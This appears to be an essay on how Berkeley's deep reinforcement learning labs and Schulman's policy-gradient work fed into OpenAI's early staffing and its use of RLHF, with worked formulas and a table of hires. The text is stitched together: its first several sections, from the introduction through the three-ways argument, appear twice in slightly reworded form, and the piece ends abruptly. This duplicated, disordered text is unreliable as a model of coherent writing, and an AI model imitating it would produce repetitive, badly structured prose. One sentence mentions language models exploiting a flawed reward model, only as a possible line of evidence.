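# Berkeley's deep reinforcement learning labs, OpenAI's early research staff and alignment by human feedback

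## Reinforcement learning, the Berkeley labs and the claim of influence

Pieter Abbeel's robotics lab at the University of California, Berkeley, was one of the labs that developed deep reinforcement learning in the 2010s. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error to earn a high score on a reward signal. In deep RL, a large neural network chooses the actions. Several people who trained in Abbeel's lab, or in the group that Sergey Levine later set up at Berkeley, went on to do research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The best known of them is John Schulman, who cofounded OpenAI in December 2015 while still finishing his doctorate under Abbeel and later led the RL team that developed ChatGPT.

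Much of ChatGPT's manner comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that turns people's judgments of a model's answers into a reward and uses that reward to train the model. RLHF is the best-known method in alignment by feedback, a wider research program that tries to make models act as people want by training them on human judgments. The timing of Schulman's work complicates the claim that his Berkeley background shaped this program, though he was a specialist in RL close to its center. He and his Berkeley coauthors published trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the first of his well-known training methods, ten months before OpenAI's founders announced the company, so TRPO came from Berkeley rather than OpenAI. OpenAI's safety team began the company's work on human feedback, and Schulman joined that work only after the company had trained GPT-3, its large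 language model of 2020.

### Rewards, policies and advantages

An RL problem has an agent, which acts, and an environment, which responds. At each step the agent is in some situation, called a state, takes an action, and receives a number, called the reward. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over one whole attempt, called an episode, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

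Two further quantities do most of the work in what follows. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of the company's free RL tutorial, defines the value $V^\pi(s)$ of a situation $s$ as the return that the agent can expect if it starts there and keeps to its policy $\pi$. The quantity $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes a particular action $a$ and keeps to the policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference:

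$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

It measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that situation.

For example, a robot arm might hold a cap over a bottle and be able to turn it clockwise or anticlockwise. A clockwise turn screws the cap on and earns 1 point, an anticlockwise turn earns nothing, and the episode ends after one turn. If the untrained policy picks each direction half the time, the value of the situation is 0.5. The clockwise turn therefore has an advantage of +0.5, and the anticlockwise turn has an advantage of −0.5.

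### The policy gradient, and how it goes wrong

A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy directly, so that actions with good results become more likely. Its basic form goes back to an algorithm called REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Schulman (2016), in *Optimizing Expectations*, his doctoral thesis, derives it as follows. Write $\theta$ for the policy's adjustable parameters (in a neural network, its weights), $\tau$ for the sequence of situations and actions in one episode, and $R(\tau)$ for its return. Then

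$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_\tau[R(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R(\tau)\right]$$

The left side is the direction of parameter change that raises the expected return fastest. The right side shows how to estimate that direction by letting the agent act, finding for each action the parameter change that would have made it more probable, multiplying that change by the return, and averaging over many episodes.

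The formula has no term for the physics of the environment. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms are zero when differentiated with respect to $\theta$ because they do not depend on it. A robot can therefore improve without a model of how bottles and caps behave, and a program can improve at producing text without a model of its readers.

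The method's drawback is that it needs a great deal of data, as the bottle cap example shows. If the arm has a single parameter $\theta$, starting at 0, and turns the cap clockwise with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the true gradient is 0.25. A clockwise attempt gives an estimate of 0.5 and an anticlockwise attempt gives 0, which average out correctly. Adding 10 points to both rewards changes neither the task nor the true gradient, but the two possible estimates become 5.5 and −5. With a step size of 1, a single anticlockwise attempt, which earns 10 points, lowers $\theta$ to −5, and the arm then turns the cap the right way in fewer than one attempt in a hundred.

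The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(s_t)$ from the return, and to credit each action only with the rewards that come after it:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_\tau[R(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\left(\sum_{t'=t}^{T-1} r_{t'} - b(s_t)\right)\right]$$

Subtracting any baseline leaves the average unchanged. The value of the situation is a near-optimal baseline, and it makes the bracketed term an estimate of the advantage. In the inflated bottle-cap game, the value is 10.5, and using it as the baseline gives exactly 0.25 for both attempts. Results in real tasks are never this exact, because the value is only an estimate and an episode may last hundreds of steps.

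Besides noise, RL has the problem that the policy generates its own training data, so a bad update also spoils what the policy learns from next. In ordinary supervised learning, the data stay fixed while the model changes. Schulman adds that a single step size usually doesn't suit a whole training run, because the statistics of situations and rewards shift as the policy does, and that policies often settle too early on one mediocre behavior. OpenAI's *Part 3*, the tutorial's chapter on policy gradients, warns against taking repeated steps on one batch of data. After the first step, the quantity being minimized is no longer connected to performance, which "could crater; in fact, it usually will". TRPO and its simpler 2017 successor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), are both attempts to prevent this by limiting how far an update can move the policy.

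### RLHF in outline

In its usual form for language models, RLHF has three stages. People first write good answers to a range of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally an RL algorithm, for years usually PPO, adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. In RL terms, the language model is the policy, the prompt is the situation, the answer is the action and the reward model supplies the reward. In 2023 Schulman told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that the resulting models are trained to produce "a single message that gets high approval from a human reader". The policy-gradient formula carries over unchanged, but unlike in the bottle-cap example, nobody writes down what counts as success.

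### From towels to torques

Abbeel received his doctorate from Stanford in 2008 as Andrew Ng's first PhD student. His doctoral work was on autonomous helicopters that learned maneuvers from a human pilot's demonstrations. He moved to Berkeley the same year and founded the Robot Learning Lab. Its first public success came in 2010, when a PR2, a two-armed wheeled robot from Willow Garage, folded towels it had never seen. Towels are hard for robots to handle because they have no fixed shape. Evan Ackerman of IEEE Spectrum relayed the group's report that the robot succeeded in all 50 trials with single towels and also folded a pile of five.

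The towel-folding robot was reliable, at least under the lab's conditions, but its skill was hand-built. MIT Technology Review's *From the Labs* (2010) described a robot that engineers had programmed to examine each towel with twin high-resolution cameras before folding it. That programming would not help with a different object, such as a coat hanger. Abbeel later recalled, in Neuroscience News' *Deep Learning*, that the algorithms fitted "a very specific set of conditions" and that the robot needed 20 minutes per towel. The group then asked how robots could acquire many skills instead of one.

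Schulman had meanwhile arrived at Berkeley to study neuroscience, after a physics degree at Caltech. He did his last lab rotation with Abbeel, liked the helicopter and towel-folding projects, and switched departments. His early project was to tie knots with the PR2 robot, as a stand-in for surgical suturing, since the lab had no surgical robot. In *A Geometry-Based Approach for Learning from Demonstrations for Manipulation*, Schulman, Ho and colleagues had a person guide the robot's grippers through each knot. Given a new rope, the robot found the most similar recorded scene, computed a smooth warping of space that carried the old rope onto the new one, and applied the same warping to the recorded gripper path. It learned five knots this way. The group presented a fuller version in Singapore in December 2013 as *Learning from Demonstrations Through the Use of Non-rigid Registration*.

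Knot tying was already a kind of learning from human input, so the lab moved from programming to learning in stages. But people had designed the warping procedure around the geometry of objects, and someone had to demonstrate every task. Schulman told Manke that after a few such projects he began to think the methods would never do anything sophisticated in the real world, because they took "so much engineering for each specific demo". Around then, deep neural networks trained on large amounts of data were producing striking results in computer vision. He asked himself how to apply deep learning to robotics, "and the conclusion I came to was reinforcement learning."

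The knot-tying paper and Schulman's thesis support his recollection well, though it deserves some suspicion because it comes ten years later, after he became famous for the choice. The paper opens with the effort it takes to program robots, much of which engineers must repeat whenever the task changes. In his thesis, Schulman says he started working on RL in 2013 because he realized that breakthroughs like those in vision and speech were coming to RL too, and would eventually dominate the special-purpose methods of robotics. In all three documents, the motive is better robots, not human values or AI safety.

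Sergey Levine joined Abbeel's lab as a postdoctoral researcher after his Stanford doctorate, and by 2014 the two were publishing together. Their approach, guided policy search, used RL differently from the policy gradients above. Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015), in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, trained a network of seven layers and 92,000 parameters to turn the PR2's camera images directly into joint torques. A simple RL method first found good movements for particular starting positions, with the location of every object known. The network then learned to reproduce those movements from the camera images through supervised learning. This took only tens of minutes of real-world practice. The robot, which the lab called BRETT (Berkeley Robot for the Elimination of Tedious Tasks), learned to screw a cap onto a bottle, hang a coat hanger on a rack, fit a block into a shape-sorting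 cube and place a toy hammer's claw under a nail. Campus Technology's *UC Berkeley Develops 'Deep Learning' for Robot* (2015) described a shift from programming a robot for each type of task to letting it learn by trial and error. International Business Times reported that this appealed for homes and offices because they change constantly.

BRETT needed 30 to 40 trials to learn each skill, according to Neuroscience News, and after mastering bottle caps it had to start from nothing to learn the lid of a jar. The researchers still wrote the goal by hand as a cost function, such as the distance between the object in the gripper and its target, which is easy enough for a coat hanger.

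Schulman, working in the same lab, kept to policy gradients and mostly to simulation, where a policy can fail thousands of times with little consequence. His thesis names Levine and Philipp Moritz as his closest collaborators, so the two lines of work overlapped. Still, PPO descends from the policy-gradient work, not from the work that made BRETT famous. After his time in the lab, Levine took a post at the University of Washington and returned to Berkeley as a professor only in 2016, so his own Berkeley group is younger than OpenAI. Any contribution he made to the company's founding generation came from his time as Abbeel's postdoc.

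Researchers outside Berkeley were also developing deep RL. Schulman attributes the explosion of interest in the field to the 2013 work of Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind in London, whose program learned to play Atari games from the screen image. He spent the spring of 2015 at DeepMind as an intern. Perhaps a few hundred specialists shared much of the knowledge he brought to OpenAI.

### Three ways a background can shape a program

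The claim that an RL background shaped alignment by feedback combines several claims that could each be true or false independently. A lab can supply people, and it can supply tools, meaning algorithms, code and the tacit skill of making them work. Its graduates can also bring a way of stating problems, so that they see "make the model behave well" as "find the reward and maximize it", where others might see a question of rules or better data.

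The supply of people is the easiest of these to check. Dated staff lists, theses and author lists show who was where and when, but little else. A company hiring deep RL specialists in 2015 would have hired from Berkeley whether or not it cared about alignment, and a name on a paper does not show who had the idea for it.

The influence of a tool can be checked mathematically, by seeing whether the update rule in an RLHF system is PPO, which Schulman and his coauthors derived for simulated robots and games. A match shows that the rule came from their work, but not how much it mattered. Experiments that replace PPO with a simpler method test its importance. If the resulting models are just as good, PPO was a convenience, and alignment by feedback could have gone ahead without it.

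The most interesting possible influence is on how researchers state the problem, but it is also the hardest to establish. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) make the fullest case for it in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*. They argue that RLHF borrows its optimization methods from control theory, where success has a clear meaning, such as using the least energy, and an optimal behavior usually exists. These methods rest on the assumptions that a reward is a stable function of situation and action and that a higher score means better behavior. Human preferences change over time, conflict between people and have no agreed optimum, so assumptions that were harmless in robotics can become blind spots in a chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a later book, also describes RLHF as combining once-distant fields while keeping their assumptions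 intact.

I find the argument persuasive about RL and much less so about Berkeley.

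## Reinforcement learning, the Berkeley labs and the claim of influence

Pieter Abbeel's robotics lab at the University of California, Berkeley, was one of the places where deep reinforcement learning developed in the 2010s. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error to earn a high score on a reward signal. In deep RL, a large neural network chooses the actions. Several people who trained in Abbeel's lab, or in the group Sergey Levine later set up at Berkeley, went on to do research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. John Schulman, the best known of them, cofounded OpenAI in December 2015 while finishing his doctorate under Abbeel, and later led the RL team that developed ChatGPT.

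Much of ChatGPT's manner comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that turns people's judgments of a model's answers into a reward and trains the model to maximize it. RLHF is the best-known method in alignment by feedback, a wider research program that tries to make models act as people want by training them on human judgments. Two facts complicate the plausible claim that Berkeley shaped this program through Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist close to its center. Schulman and his Berkeley coauthors published trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the first of his well-known training methods, ten months before OpenAI's founders announced the company, so TRPO came from Berkeley, not OpenAI. OpenAI's safety team began the company's work on human feedback, and Schulman joined that work only after the company had trained GPT-3, its large language model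 of 2020.

### Rewards, policies and advantages

A reinforcement learning (RL) problem has an agent, which acts, and an environment, which responds. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, or one full attempt, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

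Two further quantities do most of the work in what follows. In OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of the company's free RL tutorial, the value $V^\pi(s)$ of a situation $s$ is the return that the agent can expect if it starts there and keeps to its policy $\pi$. The quantity $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes a particular action $a$ and keeps to the policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference:

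$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

It measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that situation.

For example, a robot arm might hold a cap over a bottle and be able to turn it clockwise or anticlockwise. A clockwise turn screws the cap on and earns 1 point, an anticlockwise turn earns nothing, and either turn ends the episode. If the untrained policy picks each direction half the time, the value of the situation is 0.5. The clockwise turn then has an advantage of +0.5, and the anticlockwise turn has an advantage of −0.5.

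### The policy gradient, and how it goes wrong

A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy directly, so that actions with good results become more likely. Its basic form goes back to an algorithm called REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Schulman (2016), in *Optimizing Expectations*, his doctoral thesis, derives it as follows. Write $\theta$ for the policy's adjustable parameters (in a neural network, its weights), $\tau$ for the sequence of situations and actions in one episode, and $R(\tau)$ for its return. Then

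$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_\tau[R(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R(\tau)\right]$$

The left side is the direction to move the parameters to increase the expected return fastest. The right side shows how to estimate that direction by letting the agent act, finding for each action the change of parameters that would have made it more probable, multiplying that change by the return, and averaging over many episodes.

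The formula does not include the physics of the environment. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to $\theta$ removes the environment's terms because they do not depend on it. A robot can therefore improve without a model of how bottles and caps behave.

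The method's drawback is that it needs a great deal of data, and the bottle cap example shows why. Suppose the arm has a single parameter $\theta$, which starts at 0, and turns the cap clockwise with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The true gradient is 0.25. A clockwise attempt yields an estimate of 0.5 and an anticlockwise attempt an estimate of 0, which average out correctly. Adding 10 points to both rewards leaves the task and the true gradient unchanged, but the two possible estimates become 5.5 and −5. A single anticlockwise attempt, which earns 10 points, now pushes the policy hard toward turning anticlockwise. With a step size of 1, $\theta$ falls to −5, and the arm then tries the better action, turning clockwise, in fewer than one attempt in a hundred.

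The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(s_t)$ from the return, and to credit each action only with the rewards that come after it:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_\tau[R(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\left(\sum_{t'=t}^{T-1} r_{t'} - b(s_t)\right)\right]$$

Subtracting any baseline leaves the average unchanged. The value of the situation is a near-optimal baseline, and using it turns the bracket into an estimate of the advantage. In the inflated bottle-cap game the value is 10.5, and with that baseline both attempts give exactly 0.25. Results in real tasks are never this exact, because the value is only an estimate and an episode may last hundreds of steps.

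Besides noise, RL has the problem that the policy generates its own training data, so a bad update also spoils the data it learns from next. In ordinary supervised learning, the training data stay fixed while the model changes. Schulman adds that it is hard to find one step size for a whole training run, because the statistics of situations and rewards shift as the policy does. He also notes that policies often settle too early on one mediocre behavior. OpenAI's *Part 3*, the tutorial's chapter on policy gradients, cautions against taking repeated steps on one batch of data. After the first step, the quantity the algorithm minimizes is no longer connected to performance, which "could crater; in fact, it usually will". TRPO and its simpler 2017 successor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), both try to prevent this by limiting how far an update can move the policy.

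### RLHF in outline

In its usual form for language models, RLHF has three stages. People first write good answers to a range of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally an RL algorithm, for years usually PPO, adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. Schulman told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley in 2023 that the training aims at "a single message that gets high approval from a human reader". In RL terms the language model is the policy, the prompt is the situation, the answer is the action and the reward model supplies the reward. The policy-gradient formula is unchanged, but the reward model learns what counts as success from people's comparisons, whereas for the bottle cap someone wrote it down.

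### From towels to torques

Abbeel earned his doctorate at Stanford in 2008 as Andrew Ng's first PhD student, working on autonomous helicopters that learned maneuvers from a human pilot's demonstrations. He then moved to Berkeley and founded the Robot Learning Lab. An early public success came in 2010, when a PR2, a two-armed wheeled robot made by Willow Garage, folded towels it had never seen before. Towels are hard for robots to handle because they have no fixed shape. Evan Ackerman of IEEE Spectrum relayed the group's result that the robot succeeded in all 50 trials with single towels and also folded a pile of five.

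The towel folder was reliable, at least under the lab's conditions, but its skill was hand-built. MIT Technology Review's *From the Labs* (2010) described a robot that engineers had programmed to examine each towel with twin high-resolution cameras before folding it. That programming was no help with other objects, such as a coat hanger. Abbeel later recalled, in Neuroscience News' *Deep Learning*, that the algorithms fitted "a very specific set of conditions" and that the robot needed 20 minutes per towel. The group then asked how to enable robots to acquire many skills instead of one.

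Schulman had come to Berkeley to study neuroscience after a physics degree at Caltech. He did his last lab rotation with Abbeel, liked the work with helicopters and towels, and switched departments. In one of his early projects, he used the PR2 to tie knots as a stand-in for surgical suturing, since the lab had no surgical robot. Schulman, Ho and colleagues described the method in *A Geometry-Based Approach for Learning from Demonstrations for Manipulation*. A person first guided the robot's grippers through each knot. Given a new rope, the robot looked up the most similar recorded scene, computed a smooth warping of space that carried the old rope onto the new one, and applied the same warping to the recorded gripper path. It learned five knots this way. The group presented a fuller version of the work in Singapore in December 2013 as *Learning from Demonstrations Through the Use of Non-rigid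 Registration*.

The knot-tying work already involved a kind of learning from human input, so the lab did not move from programming to learning in one step. But people had designed the warping procedure around the geometry of objects, and somebody had to demonstrate every task. Schulman told Manke that after a few robotics projects he began to doubt that the methods would ever do anything sophisticated in the real world, because they took "so much engineering for each specific demo". Around then, other researchers were getting striking results in computer vision from deep neural networks. Schulman asked himself how to apply deep learning to robotics, and "the conclusion I came to was reinforcement learning".

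Schulman's recollection comes ten years later, after he became famous for the choice, but his earlier writing supports it. The knot-tying paper opens by complaining of the effort it takes to program robots, much of which engineers must repeat whenever the task changes. In his thesis, Schulman dates the start of his RL work to 2013 and says he had realized that breakthroughs like those in vision and speech were coming to RL too, and would eventually dominate the special-purpose methods of robotics. In both, he gives better robots as his reason and does not cite human values or AI safety.

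Sergey Levine joined Abbeel's lab as a postdoctoral researcher after a doctorate at Stanford, and by 2014 the two were publishing together. Their approach, guided policy search, used RL differently from the policy gradients above. In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015) trained a network of seven layers and 92,000 parameters to turn the PR2's camera images directly into torques at its joints. A simple RL method first found good movements for particular starting positions, with the researchers supplying the location of every object. The network then learned to reproduce those movements from the camera image through supervised learning. This took only tens of minutes of real-world practice. The robot, which the lab called BRETT (Berkeley Robot for the Elimination of Tedious Tasks), learned to screw a cap onto a bottle, hang a coat hanger on a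 rack, fit a block into a shape-sorting cube and place a toy hammer's claw under a nail. Campus Technology's *UC Berkeley Develops 'Deep Learning' for Robot* (2015) described a shift from programming each type of task to letting the robot learn by trial and error. International Business Times reported that this was appealing for homes and offices because they change constantly.

BRETT's generality had limits. Each skill took 30 to 40 trials to learn, according to Neuroscience News, and a robot that had mastered bottle caps had to start from scratch with a jar lid. The researchers also still wrote the goal by hand as a cost function, such as the distance between the object in the gripper and its target, which is easy enough to do for a coat hanger.

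Schulman, working in the same lab, kept to policy gradients and mostly to simulation, where a policy can fail thousands of times with little consequence. His thesis names Levine and Philipp Moritz as his closest collaborators, so the two lines of work were closely connected, but PPO developed from the policy-gradient work rather than the work that made BRETT famous. After his time in the lab, Levine took a post at the University of Washington and returned to Berkeley as a professor only in 2016. His own Berkeley group is therefore younger than OpenAI, and any contribution he made to the company's founding generation came while he was Abbeel's postdoc.

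Researchers outside Berkeley were also working on deep RL. Schulman traces the surge of interest in the field to 2013 work by Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind, a London company, on a program that learned to play Atari games from the screen image. Schulman himself was an intern at DeepMind in the spring of 2015. Much of the knowledge he brought to OpenAI was shared across the field.

### Three ways a background can shape a program

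The claim that a background in reinforcement learning shaped alignment by human feedback combines three claims, each of which could be true or false independently. The first is that the labs supplied people. The second is that they supplied tools, meaning algorithms, code and the tacit skill of making them work. The third is that their graduates brought a way of stating problems, so that they saw "make the model behave well" as "find the reward and maximize it" where others might have seen a question of rules or better data.

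The supply of people is the easiest of these to check. Dated staff lists, theses and author lists on papers show who was where and when. They establish little else, because a company that set out in 2015 to hire specialists in deep RL would probably have hired from Berkeley whether or not it cared about alignment, and a name on a paper does not show who had the idea.

The influence of a tool can be checked mathematically, by seeing whether the update rule inside an RLHF system is the one that Schulman and his coauthors developed on simulated robots and games. A match shows that the system's method descends from their work, which is a weaker claim than that the work was important. Experiments that replace PPO with a simpler method test its importance. If the resulting models are just as good, PPO was a convenience, and alignment by feedback could have gone ahead without it.

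Influence on how researchers state the problem is the most interesting possibility and the hardest to establish. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) argue for it in detail in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*. They say RLHF borrows its optimization methods from control theory, where success has a clear meaning, such as using the least energy, and the reward usually picks out an optimal behavior. These methods assume that a reward is a stable function of situation and action and that a higher score means better behavior. But human preferences drift over time, and a single function has to represent many people's conflicting wishes, so assumptions that were harmless in robotics can fail unnoticed in a chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 book, gives the same account of how once-distant fields brought their assumptions to RLHF.

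The argument is persuasive about RL but much less so about Berkeley. Lambert and colleagues trace the assumptions through Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism and Richard Bellman's equations of the 1950s, and anyone who learned RL would have inherited them. They also observe that the RLHF literature seldom mentions inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward function from an agent's behavior, although it is closely related to training a reward model. They attribute the omission to the engineering path by which a stable version of RLHF emerged. The omission counts against a strong version of the Berkeley claim. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who sat on Schulman's thesis committee, wrote a founding paper of inverse RL in 2000, and Abbeel built his doctoral work on it. If the lab's habits of thought had passed directly into RLHF, one would expect inverse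 RL to appear more often in the RLHF literature.

Better evidence about Berkeley's influence has to come from other sources. The researchers' own accounts of why they chose human feedback are direct evidence, though hindsight may have distorted them. Failures are also relevant. If language models exploit a flawed reward model much as simulated robots exploit a badly written reward, then treating alignment as a reinforcement learning problem carried over a fault typical of that approach. The most informative evidence may come from two comparison groups, the Berkeley researchers who had the same training but built quite different safety programs, and the labs that arrived at feedback training without Berkeley's graduates.

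## Staff records on who went from the Berkeley labs to OpenAI

OpenAI's founders announced it as a non-profit research company on December 11, 2015. *Introducing OpenAI* (Brockman and Sutskever, 2015) named nine founding members: Ilya Sutskever (research director), Greg Brockman (chief technology officer), Trevor Blackwell, Vicki Cheung, Andrej Karpathy, Durk Kingma, John Schulman, Pamela Vagata and Wojciech Zaremba. Only Schulman had been a doctoral student in the Berkeley labs. Later lists of founders often add the two co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, neither of whom came from the labs.

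The labs had a larger share of the advisors. Abbeel and Levine were two of the five named in the launch announcement, alongside Yoshua Bengio, Alan Kay and Vishal Sikka. The announcement doesn't show how much advice each gave, but Sutskever wrote in 2016 that Abbeel had been advising the group "since before OpenAI was born". OpenAI's early staff posts contain nothing similar about Levine, and none lists him as an employee.

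Nothing in the announcement suggests that the founders wanted RL specialists in particular. Brockman and Sutskever wrote about deep learning's results in image recognition, translation and speech, and did not mention RL. The emphasis changed within months. OpenAI's *Team++*, a spring 2016 post welcoming new staff, listed the company's current focus as RL and unsupervised learning, which looks for structure in unlabeled data. OpenAI released Gym, a toolkit for comparing RL algorithms, on April 27, going by the dates in Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN* (2016), a list of the company's posts on the Hacker News forum.

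### Hires from 2016 to 2018

OpenAI published several more welcome posts over the following year. At least ten people with some tie to Abbeel's lab had worked at OpenAI by 2018, according to these posts, theses and the affiliations on papers. Only half were his doctoral students when they joined.

| Person | Berkeley role | Start at OpenAI | Work there | Next post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | Doctoral student of Abbeel | Founding member, December 2015 | RL algorithms, ChatGPT, post-training | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines Lab |
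| Pieter Abbeel | Professor and head of the lab | Advisor, December 2015; full-time in 2016, on leave from Berkeley | RL and unsupervised learning | Covariant, then Amazon |
| Jie Tang | Former member of Abbeel's lab | Spring 2016, after almost five years at Dropbox | Gym | – |
| Rocky Duan | Doctoral student of Abbeel | Intern, summer 2016; full-time by January 2017 | Robots that imitate a single demonstration | Covariant, then Amazon |
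| Peter Chen | Doctoral student of Abbeel | Intern, summer 2016; full-time by January 2017 | Generative models, exploration in RL | Covariant, then Amazon |
| Jonathan Ho | Worked on knot tying with Schulman; at Stanford when hired | Intern, summer 2016; full-time by January 2017 | Imitation learning | Doctorate at Berkeley, then Google |
| Rein Houthooft | Visitor from Ghent University | Intern, summer 2016; full-time by January 2017 | Exploration in RL | – |
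| Igor Mordatch | Postdoc | August 2016, for a limited period | Groups of agents that learn to communicate | Google |
| Josh Tobin | Doctoral student of Abbeel | By March 2017 | Robot vision learned in simulation | Own startup, later OpenAI again |
| Joshua Achiam | Doctoral student of Abbeel and Shankar Sastry | Intern, 2017 | Safe exploration, RL tutorial, Mission Alignment | Left in July 2026 |

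Internships were the main route from the Berkeley labs to OpenAI. *Team++* introduced four regular staff with no tie to the labs (Yura Burda, Ian Goodfellow, Alec Radford and Tim Salimans). It also introduced seven summer interns, of whom Duan, Chen, Ho and Houthooft had ties to the labs. OpenAI described Duan as a PhD student who had moved from robotics into deep RL and had recently helped to teach Berkeley's course on it. Chen had founded a startup with Duan before either came to OpenAI. All four of these interns were full-time employees by January 2017, when OpenAI's *Team update* listed seven former interns who had stayed.

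OpenAI had 45 people at that point. Eight of the ten in the table had arrived, so people with a tie to the lab made up at most 18 percent of the company. Abbeel's own doctoral students, then Schulman, Chen and Duan, made up 7 percent. The share among researchers was higher, because the 45 included engineers and office staff. Still, most of OpenAI's early researchers came from elsewhere, and none of the 15 new people introduced in the January post came from Abbeel's lab. One of them, Aleks Kamko, was a recent Berkeley graduate, but he had worked on distributed machine learning and taught courses on data structures and operating systems. A count of "Berkeley people" at OpenAI would include him, although he has no bearing on whether the robotics lab influenced the company.

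PPO continued a line of research that Schulman had begun at Berkeley. Three of his four coauthors on the 2017 PPO paper appear in the welcome posts, and none of the three came from Berkeley. Filip Wolski had spent the previous few years in high-frequency trading, Prafulla Dhariwal was an undergraduate at MIT, and Alec Radford was known for his work on networks that generate images.

Abbeel, the most senior recruit from the labs, took leave from Berkeley to work at OpenAI full-time. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* gives the years as 2016 to 2017. Sutskever wrote that they would explore ways to combine unsupervised learning with RL, in the belief that this could overcome basic limits of existing RL algorithms. This was a plan for more capable agents, and Sutskever did not mention safety or learning from people's judgments, although the post was short and meant to welcome two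 new colleagues.

Brockman's *Team update* of May 2016 introduced Jie Tang, who had worked on helicopters, depth cameras and StarCraft-playing programs in Abbeel's lab before leading the team behind Dropbox's file synchronization. Tang was an experienced engineering manager, so OpenAI may have hired him more for his years at Dropbox than for his work in the lab.

When *Team++* introduced Ho, he was a Stanford PhD student developing a new approach to imitation learning. After OpenAI he went back to Berkeley and earned his doctorate with Abbeel, so the lab also gained a researcher from OpenAI. At Berkeley in 2020, Ho, Abbeel and Ajay Jain published the paper on diffusion models that set off much of the later work on image generation.

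Mordatch was less closely tied to Berkeley, having come to Abbeel as a postdoc after a doctorate at the University of Washington. When OpenAI welcomed him in August 2016, it listed him among people joining for a limited period and noted that he was due to take up a faculty post at Carnegie Mellon in September 2017, but did not mention Berkeley. None of the welcome posts mention Tobin, though he was the first author of a well-known OpenAI paper of March 2017 on training a robot's vision in randomly varied simulations so that it also works on real objects. Any count based on these posts is therefore a minimum.

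Achiam was the only member of the group whose doctorate was on safety. 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that he arrived as an intern in 2017, aged 25. He finished his Berkeley doctorate in 2021. On his personal website, *Just Josh*, Achiam gives the dissertation's title as "Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning" and says that he has mostly worked on safe exploration, the problem of how an agent can learn by trial and error without doing serious damage during the trials. This safety problem arises directly from RL, but a solution need not involve people's judgments, because a designer can write down the limits that the agent must respect, such as a maximum speed or a forbidden area. Achiam also wrote OpenAI's free RL tutorial, which helped spread the way of stating problems that he had learned at Berkeley.

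Staff lists also leave out the lab's graduates who went elsewhere. Alex Irpan was a Berkeley undergraduate until 2016. According to his website, Abbeel mentored him and he worked most closely with Schulman. He went on to robotics research at Google and then to AI safety. His connection to Schulman was as direct as that of most people in the table, but he does not appear in OpenAI's welcome posts. A list of OpenAI's employees includes only the people who made the move, so it always makes the connection look strong. Finding out whether the lab steered its members toward OpenAI or toward safety would require tracing the careers of everyone who left it and comparing them with those of graduates from similar labs.

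### Paul Christiano and the other Berkeley

Brockman's post of May 2016 also introduced Paul Christiano as a Berkeley PhD student who had written extensively about AI safety. Christiano started as an intern, became a full-time employee by January 2017 and later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team. He had not trained with Abbeel or Levine. If he had, he would be the best single piece of evidence for the Berkeley claim. Christiano writes that his doctorate was in Berkeley's theory group, where researchers prove theorems about what algorithms can and cannot do. MATS's *Paul Christiano*, a profile by a program that trains safety researchers, gives his field as statistical learning theory. The awards Brockman mentioned were for papers on optimization and online learning at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science.

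So although a Berkeley doctoral graduate led alignment work at OpenAI, it would be misleading to offer that as evidence about the robotics labs. Christiano had also published on safety before he joined, so neither the robotics labs nor OpenAI can be credited with his interest in it. Dario Amodei, who later led the safety team, also arrived with an existing interest. OpenAI introduced him in its August 2016 post as a main coauthor of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper on accidents in machine learning systems, and gave Google Brain as his previous employer. Christiano and Amodei both co-wrote the 2017 paper that began OpenAI's work on human comparisons, but nobody in the table did.

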